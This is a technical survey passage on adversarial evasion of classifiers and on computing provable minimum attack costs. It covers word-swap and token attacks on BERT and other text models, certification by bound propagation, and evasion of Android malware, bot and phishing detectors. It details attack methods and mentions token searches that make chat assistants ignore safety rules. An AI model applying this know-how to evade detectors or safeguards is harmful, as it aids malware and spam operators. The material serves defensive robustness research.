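An analyst who wants a proof can still save time by starting an exact solver from the cheapest valid attack a gradient method has found. Pal and colleagues suggest combining DASH with certified lower bounds but have not yet tested the combination.

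## Text classifiers and word substitutions

Spam filters, sentiment classifiers and fake-news detectors take text as input, and an attacker can change text only by whole characters or words. In the transformation graph for such a classifier, each node is a text and each edge is one permitted substitution. If every substitution has a cost of 1, the minimal adversarial cost is the smallest number of substitutions that changes the label.

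### How many variants a text has

If a sentence has n words and each word has k permitted substitutes, the attacker has k + 1 choices at each position and (k + 1)^n variants in total, including the original. A sentence of 20 words with 8 substitutes each has 9^20 variants, or about 1.2 × 10^19. A computer that classified a million of them per second would need about 385,000 years. For the longer film reviews in IMDB, a standard test collection, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues count a median of 10^31 variants and a maximum of 10^271 in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019).

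There are far fewer variants if the attacker may swap only a few words. The 20-word sentence has 160 variants with one swap, 12,160 with two and 583,680 with three. A computer can try all of these, and if none of them changes the label, any successful attack needs at least four swaps. Trying the variants in this order is uniform-cost search, so the first variant that changes the label provably uses the fewest swaps. A fourth swap adds almost 20 million variants and a fifth about 500 million, so most attacks on text use approximate methods.

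### HotFlip and the gradient of a swap

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, estimate the effect of every possible character swap at once. Their classifier sorts news stories into four topics and reads each character as a one-hot vector. Replacing character a with character b turns one entry of that vector from 1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1. The estimated rise in the classifier's error J is therefore

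∂J/∂x_b − ∂J/∂x_a,

where x_a and x_b are the entries for the two characters. Suppose the gradient at the last letter of "mood" is 0.2 for "d" and 1.1 for "P". The estimated effect of writing "mooP" is then 0.9. An inserted or deleted character shifts the rest of the word, so HotFlip treats it as a series of swaps.

One gradient computation estimates the gain from every possible single-character swap. HotFlip uses beam search to combine several swaps. It ranks each text by the sum of the estimated gains of its swaps and recomputes the gradient after every swap. With a beam of 10, eight steps, a text of 200 characters and an alphabet of 70, it needs about 80 gradient computations. Measuring the effect of every swap by running the classifier would take about 1.1 million runs.

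HotFlip fooled the news classifier on more than 90% of the stories even when the wrong label needed at least 90% confidence. When the wrong label needed only more than 50% confidence, HotFlip changed 4.2% of the characters on average. In one story about Soweto, changing "mood" to "mooP" changed the label from "World", at 57% confidence, to "Sci/Tech", at 95%. That attack is provably minimal because no attack can use fewer than one swap. HotFlip's attacks with two or more swaps are not proven minimal, since the beam search may have discarded a text that leads to a shorter one.

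The estimate is not an admissible heuristic either, for the same reason as the Taylor estimate for curved boundaries. It uses the slope at the current text, but a swap is a full step from one character to another, so the score can fall by more than estimated. Suppose the score must fall by 3 and the largest estimated drop from any swap is 0.9. Dividing 3 by 0.9 gives a minimum of four swaps, but if one swap actually lowers the score by 3, the true minimum is one.

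### Gradient-guided greedy search

The gradient is an even poorer guide for words, because the vectors that represent two synonyms can lie far apart. Lei and colleagues therefore use it only to choose which words to try replacing. At each step, their method picks the five words with the largest gradients, runs the classifier on combinations of their permitted substitutes, and keeps the best combination. Five words with 15 substitutes each would give about a million combinations. The short running times reported suggest that their filters usually leave far fewer, or that their code doesn't try them all.

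They compared three ways of choosing the swaps, with the same lists of substitutes for each. The target was a convolutional network, and the attacker could replace up to 20% of the words:

| Search method | Fake news | Spam emails | Yelp reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient estimate alone | 12.8% | 3.4% | 9.1% |
| Greedy search on the classifier's score | 28.4% | 24.9% | 45.0% |
| Gradient-guided greedy search | 45.4% | 45.3% | 55.9% |

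The guided search took a fifth to a third as long as ordinary greedy search. Its higher success rate may be partly because Lei and colleagues left 5% dropout on during the attack. Dropout switches off random parts of the network, so the same text could get a different score on each run. This noise can look like a gain when the search judges one swap at a time, but the effect of five swaps together is large enough to stand out. The advantage might shrink on a classifier without dropout.

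Allowing more kinds of changes helped attacks even more than improving the search. On Yelp reviews, swapping up to 10% of the words fooled a recurrent network only about 5% of the time. Paraphrasing up to 60% of the sentences before swapping words raised the success rate to almost 60%.

### Searching over a distribution of texts

Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, relax the problem differently. Transformers are the type of neural network behind most current language models, and they read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Instead of looking for one adversarial text, the attack looks for a probability distribution over tokens at each position, from which it can then draw texts. It works as follows:

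1. Give every token in the vocabulary a score at every position of the text, with a high score for the original token.
2. Turn the scores into probabilities, after adding random noise so that the result imitates a random draw. This technique is called Gumbel-softmax. A temperature setting controls how close each result comes to a one-hot vector.
3. Feed the classifier a weighted average of the token vectors at each position. The average varies smoothly with the scores, so the classifier's error has a gradient.
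4. Adjust the scores by gradient descent for 100 rounds. Besides the misclassification, the objective rewards fluent text, as judged by a language model, and similarity to the original, as judged by another measure based on language models.
5. Draw up to 100 real texts from the final distribution and run each on the classifier until one gets the wrong label.

In step 5, the attack draws whole tokens instead of rounding, and a text counts as a success only if the classifier mislabels it. On four datasets of news, encyclopedia entries and reviews, the attack lowered the accuracy of BERT, a transformer that Google released in 2018, from 93–99% to 2.5–7.1%. Finding one adversarial text took about 20 seconds.

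The method gives no lower bound on the number of swaps, and it doesn't count them, because the similarity term is a penalty that a larger gain elsewhere can outweigh. It also cannot insert or delete tokens. Even a 50-token text with a vocabulary of 30,000 requires 1.5 million scores, although a successful attack usually changes only a few tokens.

Guo and colleagues also optimised the distribution against GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, and tried the resulting texts on BERT. On news stories, BERT's accuracy fell to 8.8% after an average of 107 queries. TextFooler, a rival attack that swaps similar words, reduced it to 12.6% after 357. The two attacks search different sets of texts, because TextFooler may use only words that pass its similarity filters, while the distribution can include any token, subject to a penalty. Guo and colleagues' better result could therefore come from a better search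 or from looser rules.

### Search methods on equal terms

Many studies introduce a new search method and a new list of permitted changes at the same time, so Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Searching for a Search Method*, held the changes fixed and varied only the search. They used three lists of substitutes: a word's nearest neighbours among vectors built to keep antonyms apart, words that share units of meaning with it in the HowNet dictionary, and its synonyms in the WordNet dictionary. Automatic filters also required each substitute to be the same part of speech as the word it replaced and the altered text to stay similar to the original.

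The next table shows how often each method fooled BERT on Yelp reviews. The last two columns are for the WordNet list. The share of words changed covers only reviews on which every method fooled BERT.

| Search method | Word vectors | HowNet | WordNet | Average queries | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap words in order of importance | 33.7% | 91.9% | 54.3% | 238 | 9.4% |
| Greedy search | 39.5% | 93.2% | 63.2% | 1,480 | 4.8% |
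| Genetic algorithm | 37.6% | 89.3% | 62.1% | 8,257 | 6.7% |
| Beam search, 8 texts | 42.7% | 95.6% | 67.3% | 9,674 | 4.5% |
| Particle swarm | 47.2% | 96.6% | 74.9% | 28,971 | 9.7% |

The importance-ranking method ranks words by how much removing each one changes the score, then goes through them once, from most to least important. The genetic algorithm and the particle swarm keep 60 altered texts at a time and recombine them.

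Particle swarm fooled BERT most often but changed twice as many words as beam search, so it is a poor choice for an attacker who wants to change as few words as possible. Averaged over the tests, excluding one outlier, it needed 6.3 times as many queries as beam search (10.8 times with the outlier) for a success rate 1.2% higher. With the WordNet list, swapping words in random order fooled BERT on 53.9% of the reviews, almost as often as swapping them in order of importance, though it changed 11.2% of the words.

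The list of substitutes affected the success rate far more than the search method did. Greedy search succeeded on 39.5% of the reviews with the word-vector list and on 93.2% with HowNet, a much larger difference than between any two search methods using the same list. If a study changes both the list and the search, its results therefore don't show that the search caused the improvement.

Greedy search came within a few percentage points of beam search in most tests, and Yoo and colleagues suggest that attacks on transformers may have approximately diminishing returns. Diminishing returns would guarantee greedy search at least 63% of the best possible gain. The small gap is weak evidence for this property, because both methods are approximate and could miss the same attacks that change fewer words. Yoo and colleagues did not compute any exact minimum, so 4.5% is an upper bound on the share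 of words that an attacker must change. Researchers now also use such token searches to find strings that make chat assistants ignore their safety rules. The controlled ranking in *TROPT* (Ben-Tov and Sharif, 2026) covers those assistants and embedding models, but not text classifiers.

### Proofs that cover every substitution

Exhaustive search is feasible for short texts with few permitted changes. *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (Huang, Stanforth and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of the film comment "you've seen them a million times", which has 2,951 variants if up to three characters may change to a neighbouring key on the keyboard. Running the classifier on all of them shows whether an attack exists within that limit. The number of variants grows too fast for this to work on long texts or with many more typos.

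Interval bound propagation can bound the classifier's score on all the variants in about the time of two ordinary runs. It is the simplest form of the bound propagation used in current network verifiers, and Jia and colleagues and Huang and colleagues both applied it to text in 2019. In the version by Jia and colleagues, the classifier represents each word as a vector. For each position in the text, the method finds the smallest box that contains the vectors of the original word and all its substitutes. It then computes the lowest and highest value that each unit in the next layer can take, and repeats this for each layer up to the final score. If even the worst score within these bounds gives the right label, no combination of swaps can change the label, and the minimal adversarial cost is infinite for that list of substitutes.

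If the worst score crosses the threshold, the result is inconclusive, because the box also contains points that match no word. Suppose a film review has one word that may change, "dull", and its only substitute is "boring". The classifier represents them as (1, 0) and (0, 1), adds the two numbers, subtracts 1.5 and outputs "positive" if the result is above 0. Both words score −0.5, so the swap does not change the output. But the box that contains both points also contains (1, 1), which scores 0.5, so the method cannot certify the review.

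The box fits better if the representation changes. If "dull" were (1, 1) and "boring" (1, −1), and the score were the first number minus 1.5, the box would allow only the value 1 for the first number, and the bound would be exactly −0.5. Jia and colleagues let the classifier learn such a representation by adding the worst-case error to the training loss. Under attacks that choose the word swaps adversarially, accuracy on film reviews was 8% for an ordinary classifier, 35% for one also trained on randomly altered texts, and 75% for one trained with the bounds. Because the attacks may miss some evasions, these figures are upper bounds on the share of reviews that are safe, and so also on the share proven safe.

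Huang and colleagues limit the number of swaps, whereas a box around each position would allow every word to change at once. This limit brings the method closer to the minimal adversarial cost. They take the vectors of all texts one swap away from the original x and move each of them δ times as far from x, where δ is the permitted number of swaps. These points and x enclose a region that contains every text with up to δ swaps. For example, two swaps that move the text by d₁ and d₂ give x + d₁ + d₂, which is halfway between x + 2d₁ and x + 2d₂. If the bounds rule out any change of label for δ = 2, every attack needs at least three swaps. If beam search also finds an attack with three swaps, that attack is proved minimal without trying all the variants.

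Both methods worked on small networks. Huang and colleagues used shallow networks to make verification easier and called scaling to large models an open challenge. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) could not get a usable result from interval bounds on BERT, because the bounds widen exponentially with the number of layers. Its own method smooths the classifier by averaging over random noise, and certified 76.45% of IMDB reviews and 90.58% of Yelp reviews. Those certificates are for the smoothed classifier, so they don't apply if the defender runs the original network.

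*Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) replaces the list of substitutes with a limit on how far a paraphrase may move from the original. One language model measures that distance, as a stand-in for difference in meaning, and another classifies the text. The paper approximates both models as linear near a given text. A paraphrase within distance η of the original in the measuring model can then move the text by at most η√λ in the classifier, where λ is the largest possible ratio of the classifier's squared distance to the measuring model's. With η = 0.1 and λ = 25, the limit is 0.5, so under the linear approximation no allowed paraphrase can change the classification of a text that lies 0.6 from the decision boundary.

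This calculation is not yet a proof about the classifier itself, because real paraphrases jump from one text to another and the models are nonlinear in between. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari also show that a failed search through a finite set of paraphrases supports conclusions about the whole neighbourhood if those paraphrases cover it closely enough.

### When a substitute changes the meaning

Every search and proof in this section assumes that a permitted swap leaves the correct label unchanged. Changing "good" to "bad" in "this was a good movie" takes one swap and flips the classifier's decision, so an exact search that permitted it would return a minimal cost of 1. But the new text is not an adversarial example, because its correct label has changed too. Ebrahimi and colleagues use this case to explain why word swaps need stricter rules than typos, which usually don't stop readers from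 understanding the text.

Rules for which word substitutions to allow are hard to set. When Ebrahimi and colleagues applied HotFlip to words, they required each replacement to have a word vector close to the original's and the same part of speech, and they barred changes to common function words. Under these rules they found only 41 adversarial examples with one or two swaps, 2% of the texts that the classifier had labelled correctly. Guo and colleagues use looser penalties. In one of their examples, a story about Turkey's accession talks with the European Union becomes one about talks with "Barcelona".

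Another example from Guo and colleagues comes from a task in which the classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another. The original statement is that "no" maximum value exists for pesticides in water, which contradicts a sentence about limits on their concentration. The attack changes "no" to "varying", and the classifier's answer changes from "contradiction" to "entailment". Guo and colleagues count this as a success, but the new answer is arguably correct.

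A chain of swaps can also drift away from the original text. Jia and colleagues criticise an earlier attack that looked up neighbours for the words in the already altered text, because one swap could then allow or rule out others. They instead use the original text to fix the list of words allowed at each position. Fixed lists also make the boxes possible, since a box must contain every word that can appear in its position.

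Few studies ask people whether the altered texts still deserve their original label. Ebrahimi and colleagues had crowd workers sort 600 news stories by topic, half of them altered with character changes that fooled the classifier. The workers' median accuracy was 87.49% on the clean stories and 85.71% on the altered ones. This is good evidence that the character changes left the topic recognisable, but it doesn't carry over to word swaps. A story can also keep its topic while its facts change, as the Barcelona story does.

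Lei and colleagues tested their word and sentence changes on five people, who each saw 60 texts, half of them altered. Of the altered texts, the majority vote was correct for 100% of the Yelp reviews, 80% of the emails and 50% of the news articles. Lei and colleagues report similar results for the unaltered texts and conclude that the changes preserve the meaning. The news articles provide little evidence for this, because half of that dataset is fake news and half is real, so guessing would also be right about 50% of the time. If people can't tell fake news from real news, their labels don't show whether a paraphrase has changed the correct answer.

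Yoo and colleagues used only automatic measures of similarity, and for HowNet and WordNet they skipped the check on individual word vectors because they trusted the dictionaries. The 93.2% success rate with HowNet may therefore be due to a brittle classifier, substitutes that change the sentiment, or both.

If a substitution list contains words that change a text's true label, the reported minimum cost may be too low, although no valid attack within the list costs less. If the list leaves out good synonyms, the minimum may be too high. Real lists usually have both faults. When an exact search is feasible, the analyst can correct the first fault by letting uniform-cost search continue past its first success and showing the adversarial texts to human readers in order of cost. The first text that the readers judge to have kept its label is the cheapest valid attack within the list.

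## From feature vectors to working security systems

A* search and exact solvers return a feature vector and a proof that no permitted vector costs less, but a spammer needs a message and a malware author needs a program. The proof applies to an attacker's actual costs only to the extent that the transformation graph includes the changes the attacker can make and assigns them accurate costs.

### The inverse-mapping problem

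A detector's software computes a vector x = φ(z) from an object z, such as an account or a program, and the classifier reads only x. An attacker who has found a low-cost vector x′ that the classifier accepts must then build an object z′ with φ(z′) = x′. This is the inverse-mapping problem. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues trace it to φ in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2019). Several objects can share a vector, and some vectors correspond to no object.

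Turning a feature vector back into a real input is rarely a problem for images, because an attacker can set each pixel separately. It is harder for software. For example, the detectors that *Tarallo* (2025) covers read the sequence of calls that a running program makes to the operating system, and some sequences can't come from a working program. The mapping from programs to vectors also usually has no gradient, so an attacker can't use the classifier's gradient to work out how to change the code.

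Real changes also tend to move several features at once. A Twitter account with 50 tweets and 100 likes averages two likes per tweet. If its owner buys 50 more tweets, the average falls to one unless he also buys 100 more likes. Kulynych and colleagues dropped three such ratios from their bot detector but kept the average likes and retweets per tweet. Each edge in their graph changes only one feature, so in the graph an owner can buy tweets without lowering these averages.

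Pierazzi and colleagues call such unintended changes side-effect features and write them as η. If the attacker wants to change the original vector x by δ, the object he builds has the vector x + δ + η. The side effects can raise or lower the classifier's score, and the same addition may have different side effects in two different programs.

Minimal attacks are especially sensitive to side effects because they stop just past the decision boundary. Adding three replies to the toy bot account brings its score to −0.2, so a side effect that adds 0.3 would turn the label back to "bot". To guard against this, an attacker has to move the score further past the boundary, which raises the attack's cost.

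A transformation graph can represent side effects if each edge stands for a real action with a known effect on all the features. Uniform-cost search still works, but A* needs a different heuristic. An action that costs 1 and changes 30 features costs less than the distance it covers, so the distance formula may overestimate the remaining cost. For a linear score, an analyst can instead divide the gap between the current score and the decision threshold by the largest drop in score per unit of cost that any action could produce.

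Bundled features also make the problem harder to solve exactly. Suppose each of n features lowers the score by 1, the gap is n, and each action switches on a fixed group of features. The attacker then needs the fewest groups that together contain every feature, which is the NP-hard set cover problem. If the attacker could switch on each feature separately at equal cost, sorting would solve the problem.

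### Constraints on real objects

Pierazzi and colleagues list four kinds of constraint that an altered object must satisfy:

1. **Available transformations.** The attacker can make only certain changes. For example, he may be able to add code but not remove it.
2. **Preserved semantics.** The object must still do its job. No algorithm can decide in general whether two programs behave identically, so Pierazzi and colleagues require the altered object to pass the same set of tests as the original.
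3. **Plausibility.** The object must look genuine to a person who inspects it. Checking this often takes human judges.
4. **Robustness to preprocessing.** The change must survive any cleaning that happens before classification, such as removing unused code from a program or noise from a recording. In the extended version of the paper, Cortellazzi, Quiring and colleagues (2025) replace this constraint with "absent artifacts".

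For text, the second constraint is the question of whether a word swap keeps the meaning.

Researchers disagree about whether the last two are necessary. According to *DroidBreaker* (2026), a study of attacks on Android malware detectors, no machine-learning detector has yet included the cleaning steps that would remove such changes. It also points out that an altered app may only need to get past the detector, which is a different goal from convincing a human analyst.

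Each constraint takes options away from the attacker, so if a defender who wants a guarantee assumes a constraint that her system doesn't enforce, the computed minimum may be higher than the real one.

### The direction of the error

Let m be the minimum cost computed on the graph. Let m* be the lowest cost at which a real attacker can get a working object past the detector, or infinity if no attacker can. Two conditions relate m and m*.

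The graph covers the attacker if, for every real evasion, it contains a path to the resulting object's vector that costs no more than the evasion costs the attacker. Then m, the lowest cost of any path to a misclassified vector, is at most m*, the cost of the cheapest real evasion. This holds because the graph contains a path of cost at most m* to the vector of that cheapest evasion, and the detector misclassifies that vector.

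The graph is realisable if, for every path to an adversarial example, the attacker can build a working object with that example's feature vector at a cost no greater than the path's. The cheapest path then corresponds to a real attack that costs no more, so m ≥ m*. If both conditions hold, the computed minimum equals the real one.

A security guarantee needs only the first condition. The graph may contain any number of vectors that match no real object, and m is still a lower bound on the attacker's cost. Each type of mistake therefore has a known direction:

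| Mistake in the graph | Error in the computed minimum | Result for the defender |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves out a real action | may be too high | guarantee may fail |
| Charges too much for an action | may be too high | guarantee may fail |
| Includes an impossible action | may be too low | guarantee holds but understates security |
| Charges too little for an action | may be too low | guarantee holds but understates security |

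If a graph contains mistakes of both kinds, its minimum is not a bound in either direction.

Pierazzi and colleagues prove two theorems that correspond to these conditions without the prices. The first is that a real attack can exist only if an attack on the feature vector exists within the permitted changes. The second is that a real attack must exist if there is such an attack on the vector and the attacker can carry out every permitted change to the vector exactly. The first is more useful to a defender because if an exact solver finds no adversarial example in a region that contains every vector the attacker can produce, no real object evades the detector.

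The reverse doesn't follow, because an attack on the vector may have no real counterpart. *Phantomware* (2026) points out that a working malware variant that evades a given detector may not exist, and that an attack may produce no variants from a given sample. The minimum on the graph can therefore be finite while the real minimum is infinite.

Each altered object that still works and evades the detector proves an upper bound on m*. *DeepTrust* (2025) describes a benchmark for Android detectors with one track that alters the feature vectors, which have up to 1,461,078 yes/no features, and another that alters the apps themselves. Neither track computes exact minimums, so a detector that survives both could still fail against attacks that weren't tried.

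### The bot study's features and prices

The bot study by Kulynych and colleagues uses two graphs, and each underestimates some costs and overestimates others. In the first graph, every one-bucket step has the same cost. Some of these steps are impossible, such as making an account younger, so the computed minimum may be too low. The graph also overestimates the cost of buying an older account, because it counts a step for every age bucket skipped, although the owner makes only one purchase. The average of 2.2 changes is exact for bucket steps but is therefore not a bound on the number of actions an owner has to take.

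The graph also leaves out what the owner loses by changing the account. Kulynych and colleagues point out that a bot account is still a bot whatever changes its owner makes, so the second constraint seems to be satisfied automatically. But an account that exists to advertise may be worth much less after its owner deletes hundreds of tweets. Leaving out this loss makes the computed minimum too low, so a guarantee that evasion requires at least that much still holds.

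The second graph uses dollar prices, and Kulynych and colleagues describe its path costs as lower bounds on what the attacker pays. This is partly correct, because they charge only for reaching the nearest edge of the next bucket. But the $2 price for a reply is what a service charges to write one. A bot's owner has software that posts automatically, so an extra reply may cost almost nothing. The graph also leaves out switching to another type of app.

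Each of these mistakes is enough to break the guarantee. The accounts with no successful attack are safe only from an owner who is limited to the price list. The graph's prices for likes are too low, as described earlier, but that error doesn't restore the guarantee because it may not affect the same accounts by the same amount.

A defender could repair the graph by adding the missing actions, such as switching apps and buying an older account, and setting each price no higher than the lowest any attacker could pay. This would give a valid lower bound on the attacker's cost, but for many accounts the bound might be only a few cents.

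### Android detectors and added features

Android malware detectors are a common test case for evasion, and many use yes/no features. Drebin, the detector in several of these studies, examines an app's files without running it. It records whether particular strings are present, such as a requested permission, a system call or a web address. A linear support vector machine then adds up the weights of the strings present and flags the app if the total is 0 or more.

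Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2017), in *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!*, explain why attackers find it easier to add features to an Android app than to remove them. An app that requests an extra permission behaves as before, but one that loses a permission it needs may stop working. Removing features from the code is also risky, because Android checks an app while it runs and closes it if the code is inconsistent. Demontis and colleagues therefore model one attacker who can only add features and another who can also remove them from the code, but not from the file that lists the permissions.

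If an attacker can only add features, every edge in his graph switches a feature from 0 to 1. An attacker who can also remove features has all these edges and more, so his shortest path to evasion is never longer. Demontis and colleagues describe removal as difficult but not impossible, so a defender who models only additions may overestimate her security.

The hardened detector Sec-SVM limits the size of each weight during training. By the formula used for the A* heuristic, an attacker who starts from a score f must change at least f/D features, where D is the largest absolute weight. Limiting the weights lowers D, which raises this lower bound unless the scores shrink too.

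Suppose an app scores 5.8 on two detectors, one ordinary and one hardened. On the ordinary detector, the most useful additions to the app lower the score by 3, 2 and 1.5 points, so the attacker needs three. On the hardened one, no addition lowers the score by more than 0.5 points, so the attacker needs at least twelve, which makes this detector look four times as hard to evade.

This comparison assumes that the attacker must change each feature separately. If a single harmless component adds fifteen such features to the app, he can evade either detector by adding that component. Twelve is a correct lower bound on the number of changed features but not on the attacker's work, because he can make all the changes in one step.

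### The Android experiment of Pierazzi and colleagues

Pierazzi and colleagues tested this on 152,632 harmless and 17,625 malicious real apps from 2017 and 2018, training the detectors Drebin and Sec-SVM on a random 66% of them. The attacker knows the detector completely but can only add code that is taken from harmless apps and never runs. A greedy search ranks the possible additions by their total effect on the score, including estimated side effects, and stops when the predicted label flips. In a stricter version, the search continues until the score is typical of harmless apps.

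The test set contained 5,952 malicious apps. Before any alteration, Drebin caught 5,330 of them (90%) and Sec-SVM caught 4,108 (69%). The attack produced an evasive version of every caught app it could process, for both detectors and both goals. Altering an app took less than 100 seconds in most cases and never more than about 33 minutes.

Evading Sec-SVM required adding more features, as its design intends. But the altered apps had similar overall statistics whichever detector they were built to evade, and most stayed within the range of harmless apps. Pierazzi and colleagues conclude that the number of changed features overstates how much protection Sec-SVM gives. The hardening also made detection worse, which is easy to overlook in a study of evasion costs. Sec-SVM missed 31% of the malicious apps without any attack, so the minimal adversarial cost of those apps was zero.

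The 100% success rate excludes apps on which the code-analysis library crashed, and those might be harder to alter. Pierazzi and colleagues made sure that the altered apps installed and started, and to preserve the apps' behaviour they relied on the added code never running. The search was greedy, so its results are upper bounds on the minimum cost of evasion. The results also come from a research detector that examines files without running them, and from apps that are now eight or nine years old.

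An earlier attack used a similar approach but, according to Pierazzi and colleagues, broke most of the apps it altered, typically after about ten changes. Evading Sec-SVM takes more than 50 changes on average, so a defender who had tested it only with the earlier attack would probably have thought it safe.

Later work has not settled how often real evasions exist. *REPLICANT* (2026) describes adding code fragments from harmless apps as the most established way to meet the four constraints on Android. *Phantomware* warns that results vary a lot between attack strategies, especially when few malware samples are available. These claims are compatible, because an attack that succeeds against one detector and one collection of apps doesn't show that every sample has an evasive variant.

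### Detectors that additions can't fool

If attackers can only add features, a defender can train a monotonic detector, whose score never falls when a feature is added. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) defines robustness in terms of programs instead of vectors. A detector is robust if, whenever it flags a program, it also flags every program an attacker can derive from it. A monotonic detector has this property by design against attackers limited to additions, so the minimal adversarial cost of every program it flags is infinite, and no search is needed to find it.

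The drawback is lower accuracy. Pierazzi and colleagues report that an earlier monotonic detector for Windows malware had many false alarms and a 13% lower average detection rate. Experts also had to choose its features by hand, because a feature that attackers can easily remove would undermine the guarantee.

They also suggest that an attacker might start from a harmless program and add malicious parts to it. If the features of those parts survive, the combined program scores at least as high as the parts alone, so a detector that flags the parts also flags the program. The detector may miss the combined program if it flagged the original malware only because of features that the attacker left behind.

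### How attackers evade deployed detectors

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that attackers of working systems use much simpler methods than those in most research, and that security teams therefore haven't made defences against adversarial examples a priority. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures, and found no incident that involved adversarial examples.

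Apruzzese and colleagues then obtained data from a security company's phishing detector, which uses deep learning. In July 2022, the detector could not confidently classify some 9,000 web pages, so human experts had to judge them. The vast majority of the phishing pages in this set were unlike anything in the training data. In a small sample of the rest, the researchers found tricks that phishers have used for decades.

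This sample can't show whether anyone computes attacks. A page that the detector misclassified with high confidence would not have reached the experts, and the incident database would not contain an evasion that nobody noticed. Apruzzese and colleagues answer the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)".

The company sends pages that score near the decision boundary to human experts, and a minimal attack ends just past that boundary. To avoid review, an attacker has to reach a score that the system accepts automatically. A defender should therefore compute the minimal attack that meets this stricter goal, which is like the 75% confidence in the bot study.

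Other phishing detectors compare a page's appearance, especially its logo, with that of known brands' pages. According to *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models* (2024), attackers evade them mainly by attacking the pipeline around the model, by imitating harmless logos, or by simple means such as removing the logo. An exact search over small changes to the logo's feature vector would miss at least the pipeline attacks and the simple ones.

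Apruzzese and colleagues also describe Facebook's spam detection, which has several layers. The first layers are meant to stop attacks at scale, such as those that send many queries. All the layers combine machine learning with other techniques, and deep learning is most useful in the last one, which few events reach. The system doesn't respond immediately and bases its decision on several layers, so a spammer can't easily tell which part stopped him.

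The cost of evading such a system depends on each model's minimum and on how the parts connect. If an attacker must get past every layer, the cost is at least the highest of the layers' minimums, because any successful attack also fools each layer. If there are alternative routes, the attacker needs only one, and the cost is the lowest of their minimums. In a system like Facebook's, a proven minimum of $50 for the last layer would not protect against spam that an earlier layer accepts without sending it to the last one. Phishing pages without logos are a similar case.

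The cost of an attack also includes the attacker's time. In a 2021 contest, teams had to get phishing pages past a detector they could only query. The winners needed 320 queries and the third-placed team needed 608, with both relying only on their own expertise. But the winners submitted last and the third-placed team first, so the winning attack may have taken more days of work. Apruzzese and colleagues found 88 papers on adversarial machine learning among 1,549 published at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Only three of the 88 gave a cost in money, and none counted human effort.

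### The case for exact minimums and the main objection

When the minimum evasion cost is computed exactly, a weak attack can't make the detector look safe. Pierazzi and colleagues broke Sec-SVM after an earlier attack had apparently been too unstable to do so, and the intrusion detector that Silva and colleagues tested also looked robust until they used better attacks. No better attack can lower a proven minimum for the same model, allowed changes and cost function.

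Critics reply that real attackers don't know the classifier and use easy tricks that the proof doesn't cover. The guarantee still holds against attackers who don't know the classifier, because they can't evade it with less than the proven minimum effort. It can fail when attackers use tricks outside the proof, since those may take less effort than that minimum.

*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that attackers lack information about deployed network intrusion detectors. Outsiders can't see the model's gradients or get answers to their queries, and the features are so closely linked that attackers often can't change them freely. The paper cites research that found no concrete evidence of any real intruder using gradients, and it describes blind changes, which require no knowledge of the model, as the most practical attacks.

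None of this invalidates a lower bound, since knowing less never lowers the cost of an attack. But the minimum may be far below the cost to a typical attacker, so a defender who relied on the minimum alone might spend money on a threat that hardly exists. The paper uses this argument against expensive defences.

An attacker's ignorance of a system also protects it less than it seems to if the attacker can experiment. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) reports a search that uses gradients to attack a deployed system. It suggests that an attacker without gradients could try random changes and keep the best, but doesn't test this. If it is true, lack of access makes the search longer but the final attack no harder to carry out. A defender can therefore slow attackers down by limiting queries, but this doesn't make the easiest successful attack any harder.

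The second part of the objection is more damaging. If a phisher can remove a logo or a bot can post from a different app, and the graph doesn't contain that action, the computed minimum may be far above the real one. A better solver doesn't help, because the proof covers only the actions in the graph. The defender has to study how attackers behave and add any missing actions. Data like the phishing company's 9,000 uncertain pages would help.

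How closely a graph can match an attacker's real options varies between domains. Prices for social media accounts are public and the list of actions is short, so a careful analyst might come close to covering everything an attacker could do. In the exact test on intrusion detectors, the budget was a range for each feature, but the attacker's real options were certainly more varied. For programs, nobody has a complete list of actions and their effects, because one addition can change many features in ways that depend on the host program.

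### Retraining and drift

A computed minimum cost applies to one version of a detector. When the defender retrains it on new data, every weight can change, and so can the cheapest attack. An analyst who knows how much the scores have changed may still be able to use some of the old result. Suppose retraining changes the score of every relevant input by at most e. Any input that the new detector accepts, with a score of 0 or less, had a score of at most e on the old one. The minimum cost of reaching a score of at most e on the old detector is therefore a lower bound on the new minimum.

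In the toy bot detector, the account with a score of 1.0 needs three more replies to reach 0. If retraining moves no score by more than 0.3, a successful attack on the new detector must bring the old score down to 0.3 or less, which takes at least two replies. This gives a lower bound of two for the new detector without another search. Larger changes soon reduce the bound to zero, and the analyst then has to search again, which is easy for a linear detector but could take days for a hardened tree ensemble.

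Retraining also makes evasion harder. Pierazzi and colleagues note that their collection of code fragments stays useful only as long as the classifier's weights don't change much. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) argues that evasion is especially impractical against detectors that change over time, and criticises earlier reviews for ignoring such changes. An attack that barely crosses the old boundary is most likely to fail after an update. But frequent updates can also make the defender's proofs out of date, and a lower bound protects her only if she knows it still holds.

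Detectors also become less accurate over time because harmful and harmless inputs both change, which researchers call concept drift. Pierazzi and colleagues excluded this effect by mixing apps from 2017 and 2018 in both the training and the test data. Otherwise they couldn't have told whether an app evaded the detector because of their attack or because malware had changed in the meantime. They add that nobody yet knows how drift and deliberate evasion are related.

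Drift matters for a proven minimum because the calculation starts from inputs that the detector catches. If a new phishing campaign looks unlike anything in the training data, the detector may miss it from the start, and the attacker then doesn't have to change anything. Apruzzese and colleagues examined phishing pages on which the detector was uncertain rather than confidently wrong, and most were of this unfamiliar kind.

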